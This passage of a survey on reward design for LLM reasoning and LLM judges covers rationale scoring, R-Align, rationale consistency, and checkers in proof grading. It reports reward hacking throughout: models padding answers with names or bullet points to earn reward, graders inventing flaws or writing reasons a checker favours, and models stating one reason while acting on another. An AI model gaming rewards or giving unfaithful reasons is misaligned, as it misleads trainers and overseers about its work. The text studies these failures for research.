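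The product gives a correct answer no credit if its rationale scores 0, so a grader that misreads an unusual but valid solution can cancel the reward. Using the sum only when the answer is correct avoids this, and several training methods do something similar. *LongTraceRL* (2026) scores reasoning by how many relevant names from the source documents it mentions, but adds that score only when the answer is correct. Otherwise, a model could earn points by listing names. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a programming method with the same restriction, and another that compares reasoning quality only among correct responses.

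Such restricted rewards can still improve on answer-only training. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward made models worse at abductive problems, which involve inferring an explanation from evidence. Giving the reasoning a weight of 0.2 in the reward restored their performance.

Xie and colleagues instead add the rubric signal for each step to the signal for the final answer, so a good step in a failed solution can still earn credit. If half the attempts are correct, the answer signal is about +1 for correct attempts and −1 for wrong ones. A step in a wrong solution that scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on the rubric then has a total of +0.5, so training makes it more likely. Xie and colleagues state that a response can't inflate its overall signal by gaming the rubric, but this calculation shows that it can inflate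 the signal for individual steps. Their method does prevent rubric scores from changing the baseline against which it compares the final answers.

The results suggest that adding the scores can be worth the risk when the rubric lists specific steps that a judge can check. The advantage over a response-level rubric was largest on problems where the untrained model had written the longest solutions, reaching 13.4 points in the top fifth of one benchmark. Multiplying the scores would give every attempt 0 most often on those same problems. But if the grader scores only how convincing a rationale sounds, adding the scores would reward the persuasive wrong answers that the key was supposed to exclude.

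## Supervising the grader's own reasons

LLM judges and generative reward models also write reasons for their verdicts. Developers usually train these graders on the verdict alone, so a grader that picks the right response gets full credit whatever reasons it gives. Several research teams have tried scoring the reasons too.

A grader that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason can still mislead training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One response comforts the user and lists advice, while the other explains the role of the amygdala. The grader picks the comforting response, as a person would, but because of its bullet points. This does no harm on that pair, but over many pairs a model in training could earn the same reward by adding bullet points to a cold response. Yue and Vance's results suggest that such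 an error would spread widely, because a model can reproduce formatting in any answer.

The argument depends on the written reason being related to the verdict. But models can give one reason and act on another, as when they adopted a professor's suggested answer without mentioning the professor. So it takes an experiment to find out whether correcting the written reasons improves the verdicts.

### Comparing the grader's reasons with people's

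Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, introduce a measure called rationale consistency. They took 1,000 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose the better response and explained why. The measurement has four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the experts' explanations into separate, specific points and drops vague remarks. Each pair has three to seven points, or 4.4 on average.
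2. The grader lists five reasons, starting with the most important, and then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model matches the two lists and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the grader's reasons can match only one human point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times.
4. The match scores are added up and divided by the number of human points. Rationale consistency is the average over all pairs.

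One user wanted ads for a product called Tips, each within 100 characters, that included the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress. The experts preferred response B and made four points: A never names Tips, uses hashtags, and exceeds 100 characters, and B leaves out playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B. The reasons o3 gave covered three of the four points, for a score of 75%. The reasons o3-mini gave scored 0%. They were B's emoji, its clear labels, and its compliance with the limit, which o3-mini inferred from the heading "Under 100 Characters".

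Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. Overall, o3 and o3-mini agreed with the experts' verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Even the best models scored only around 0.4 on rationale consistency. Replacing the Qwen matching model with DeepSeek-R1 barely changed the scores.

A low score doesn't prove that a grader's reasons are bad, because a valid point that no expert made gets no credit. The measure is also lenient on false reasons, because each one uses up only one of the grader's five places.

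### Rewarding reasons and verdicts together

To train a grader, Wang and colleagues multiply the two scores, as some developers do with answers and rationales:

reward = reason quality × verdict correctness

Verdict correctness is 1 or 0. Reason quality depends on how many human points the grader matches and how early in its list the matches come. For each matching reason, the researchers calculate the fraction of reasons up to and including that one that match. They add these fractions and divide by the number of human points. If the grader matches three of four human points and lists those matches first, the quality is (1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.75. If two irrelevant reasons precede them, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or 0.36.

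The researchers trained two Qwen3 models in this way and two others on verdicts alone. RM-Bench tests whether a grader detects subtle differences despite distracting style, and JudgeBench uses hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Grader | Training reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
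| Qwen3-30B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Better reasons therefore came with better verdicts, which would be surprising if the two were unrelated.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that only praised one response, without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward included reasons, consistency rose to 0.37. On a separate set of creative writing, rewarding reasons raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25, but verdict-only training lowered it to 0.17.

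Rewarding reasons alone didn't work either. The grader learned to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

Wang and colleagues then used the 30-billion-parameter graders to train another model. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, that model scored 69.1% when trained with the grader that had been trained on reasons, and 62.0% when trained with the verdict-only grader. On hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The seven-point gain in creative writing is weak evidence of better writing, because an LLM judge decides the scores and Liu and colleagues' refusing model also scored highly on the same kind of task.

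### Counting right verdicts with wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues looked for a link between a grader's reasons and the quality of the models trained with it. They compared two open graders that are about equally accurate on HelpSteer3.

| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| Share of right verdicts with wrong reasons | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| Verdict and reasons both right | 30.6% | 44.5% |

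Each grader then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B model. The reward rose in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as grader, the model's average score on outside benchmarks improved, but with RRM-32B it dropped sharply.

Across seven graders, how often a grader got both the verdict and the reasons right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained models' average performance, depending on the benchmark used to test the graders. Verdict accuracy alone correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of this difference comes from one grader, RRM-32B. Recalculating from the paper's results without it gives correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for right verdicts with right reasons and 0.65 to 0.81 for verdict accuracy. The measure that includes reasons still predicts performance better, but six graders are too few to show by how much.

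Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, so they are also less independent than the experts' points in the Qwen team's paper. For HelpSteer3 it merged several people's reviews, but for the other two benchmarks it saw only which response had won, so its reasons are themselves justifications written after the answer. Gemini 3 Pro also decided whether each grader's reasons agreed with the references, and when it was graded itself, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of any model. The measure must partly reflect agreement with Gemini. In a check of 53 cases, its decisions about whether reasons agreed mostly matched people's, with an F1 score of 0.90.

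Lai and colleagues' training method, R-Align, gives a grader a reward of 1 only if both its verdict and its reasons are right. For Qwen3-14B, R-Align reduced the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 29.2%, while training on verdicts alone raised it to 46.9%.

Models trained with R-Align graders averaged about two points higher on eight benchmarks than models trained with verdict-only graders. The advantage was smaller on the five benchmarks that can be scored mechanically, such as AIME and coding tests. With 14-billion-parameter graders, the average on those five was 57.0% after R-Align training and 55.8% after verdict-only training. The model had scored 57.8% before either kind of training, so both lowered its score, but R-Align lowered it less.

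### Scoring reasons without a reference

Human explanations are expensive, and a grader can have good reasons that differ from them. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore treat a grader's rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that has to support its verdict without outside help. It gets three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Soundness** is whether the claims are true and the inferences valid. A conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it rests on.
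- **Coverage** is how many of the important issues the rationale addresses. A language model lists these issues in advance, without seeing the rationale or the verdict.
- **Decision support** is whether the verdict follows from the conclusions on each criterion, such as correctness or clarity. Criteria that the rationale leaves open count against the verdict.

The overall quality is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall quality 0.

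In one example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gets 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply, makes further slips and ends up with about five minutes. Two sampled judgments both prefer A:

| | First judgment | Second judgment |
|---|---|---|
| View of B's five minutes | Wrong, because of a faulty conversion | Factually correct |
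| Main reason for choosing A | B's calculation is wrong | A uses the standard simplification |
| Soundness | 0.944 | 0.232 |
| Coverage | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Decision support | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Overall quality | 0.981 | 0.488 |

Verdict-only training would treat the two judgments as equally good. Decision support can't distinguish between them either, because the second judgment is consistent with its own false claim.

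Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each comparison and trained graders to prefer the better ones. They always ranked a right verdict above a wrong one. When all eight verdicts were right, they paired the best-argued judgment with the worst-argued one. Adding these pairs to verdict-only training raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench, counting a comparison as correct only if the grader got it right with the responses in both orders.

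The reasons also became more responsive to the evidence. When the researchers edited a response to change an important issue, Llama's rationale reflected the change 88.9% of the time, up from 64.5%. This shows that the rationale depends on the responses but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that it describes how the grader reached its verdict.

Coverage is the weakest part. GPT-4o-mini, which listed the important issues, found only 29% of those that people had marked in a test set. When the researchers deleted key issues from rationales, the overall score fell noticeably in 67% of cases, compared with about 90% when rationales contained invented evidence.

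### Explanations and irrelevant labels

If a grader's reasons come from the responses, an irrelevant label shouldn't change them. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this on five open judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests, one model summarised the same document twice, keeping the content the same. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other by older software, then swapped the labels or replaced them with meaningless badges.

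Adding labels clearly changed the verdicts. Mistral-7B chose summary 1 in 550 of 1,000 cases without labels and in all 1,000 with them. But it did the same when the labels were swapped, so its choice didn't depend on which label each summary had.

The evidence on explanations is harder to interpret. When the verdict stayed the same, the wording leaned toward the label in about 43% of Mistral's explanations, 25% to 35% of Llama's and at most 10% of the other judges'. The paper gives no matching figure for explanations written without labels, so it is unclear how much of this the labels caused. It also reports that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the paper's formula, this means the numerical representations of the two texts pointed in roughly opposite directions, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries.

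The tests of style gave more believable results. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 30% to 55% of the explanations reflected the padding, for instance by treating length as detail. The share was 15% to 26% when the judge first had to write notes with quotations and then score the summaries from those notes alone. Like commit-first grading, this method locks in part of the work before the verdict. Judges using it declared a tie in over 80% of cases, with or without labels. Ties were usually right, since two people called at least 92 of 100 sampled pairs equal, but the results don't show how well the method detects real differences.

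### Checking the checker in proof grading

All the training methods above use a second model to score the grader's reasons. That model can make mistakes too, and the grader may learn to write whatever reasons it scores highly. Adding a third model to check the second would create the same problem again.

The objection is weaker when the second model can compare the grader's reasons with an expert's. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had experts mark the errors in 888 proofs written by language models, then asked other models to grade the same proofs without the experts' notes.

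| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had the wrong reasons. The second model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the graders' reasons with the experts' notes. As a grader, it accepted 61% of the invalid proofs, but when given the notes, its assessments agreed with people's 96.7% of the time. Comparing two accounts of an error is evidently much easier than finding the error, so a weak grader can be a good second checker if someone writes the notes.

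*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a grader for mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to check against a key. The grader lists the flaws it finds and gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps or 0 for one with a fatal error. At first, its reward depended only on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws.

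To prevent this, experts rated a sample of the grader's reports, and the researchers trained a second checker to predict those ratings. The checker judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. The researchers multiplied the grader's reward by the checker's rating. The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the same checker supplied both the ratings and the reward, so part of the increase could come from the grader learning to write reports the checker rates highly. The accuracy of the grader's scores did not change.

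The second checker matters more when the grader examines a proof many times. Suppose each pass has a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw. Sixty-four independent passes would almost certainly find it. But if each pass also has a 5% chance of inventing a flaw in a sound proof, 64 passes would raise at least one false objection against 96% of sound proofs. A checker that dismisses invented flaws makes repeated grading usable. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues labelled new proofs this way without human grading, and they report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

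This answers only half of the objection. The checker can reject a flaw that doesn't exist, but it has nothing to check when the grader reports no flaw. Repeated passes help catch flaws that the grader sometimes notices, but not kinds of error that it always misses. C. Zhou's three-judge panel had the same limitation.

The strongest evidence that the system did not simply learn to satisfy its own checks is that experts graded the final model's best proofs and credited it with full solutions to five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of its own checks, and on the other problems it usually identified the real gaps in its proofs. Shao and colleagues did not report a version trained without the second checker, so how much that checker contributed to these results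 is unknown.
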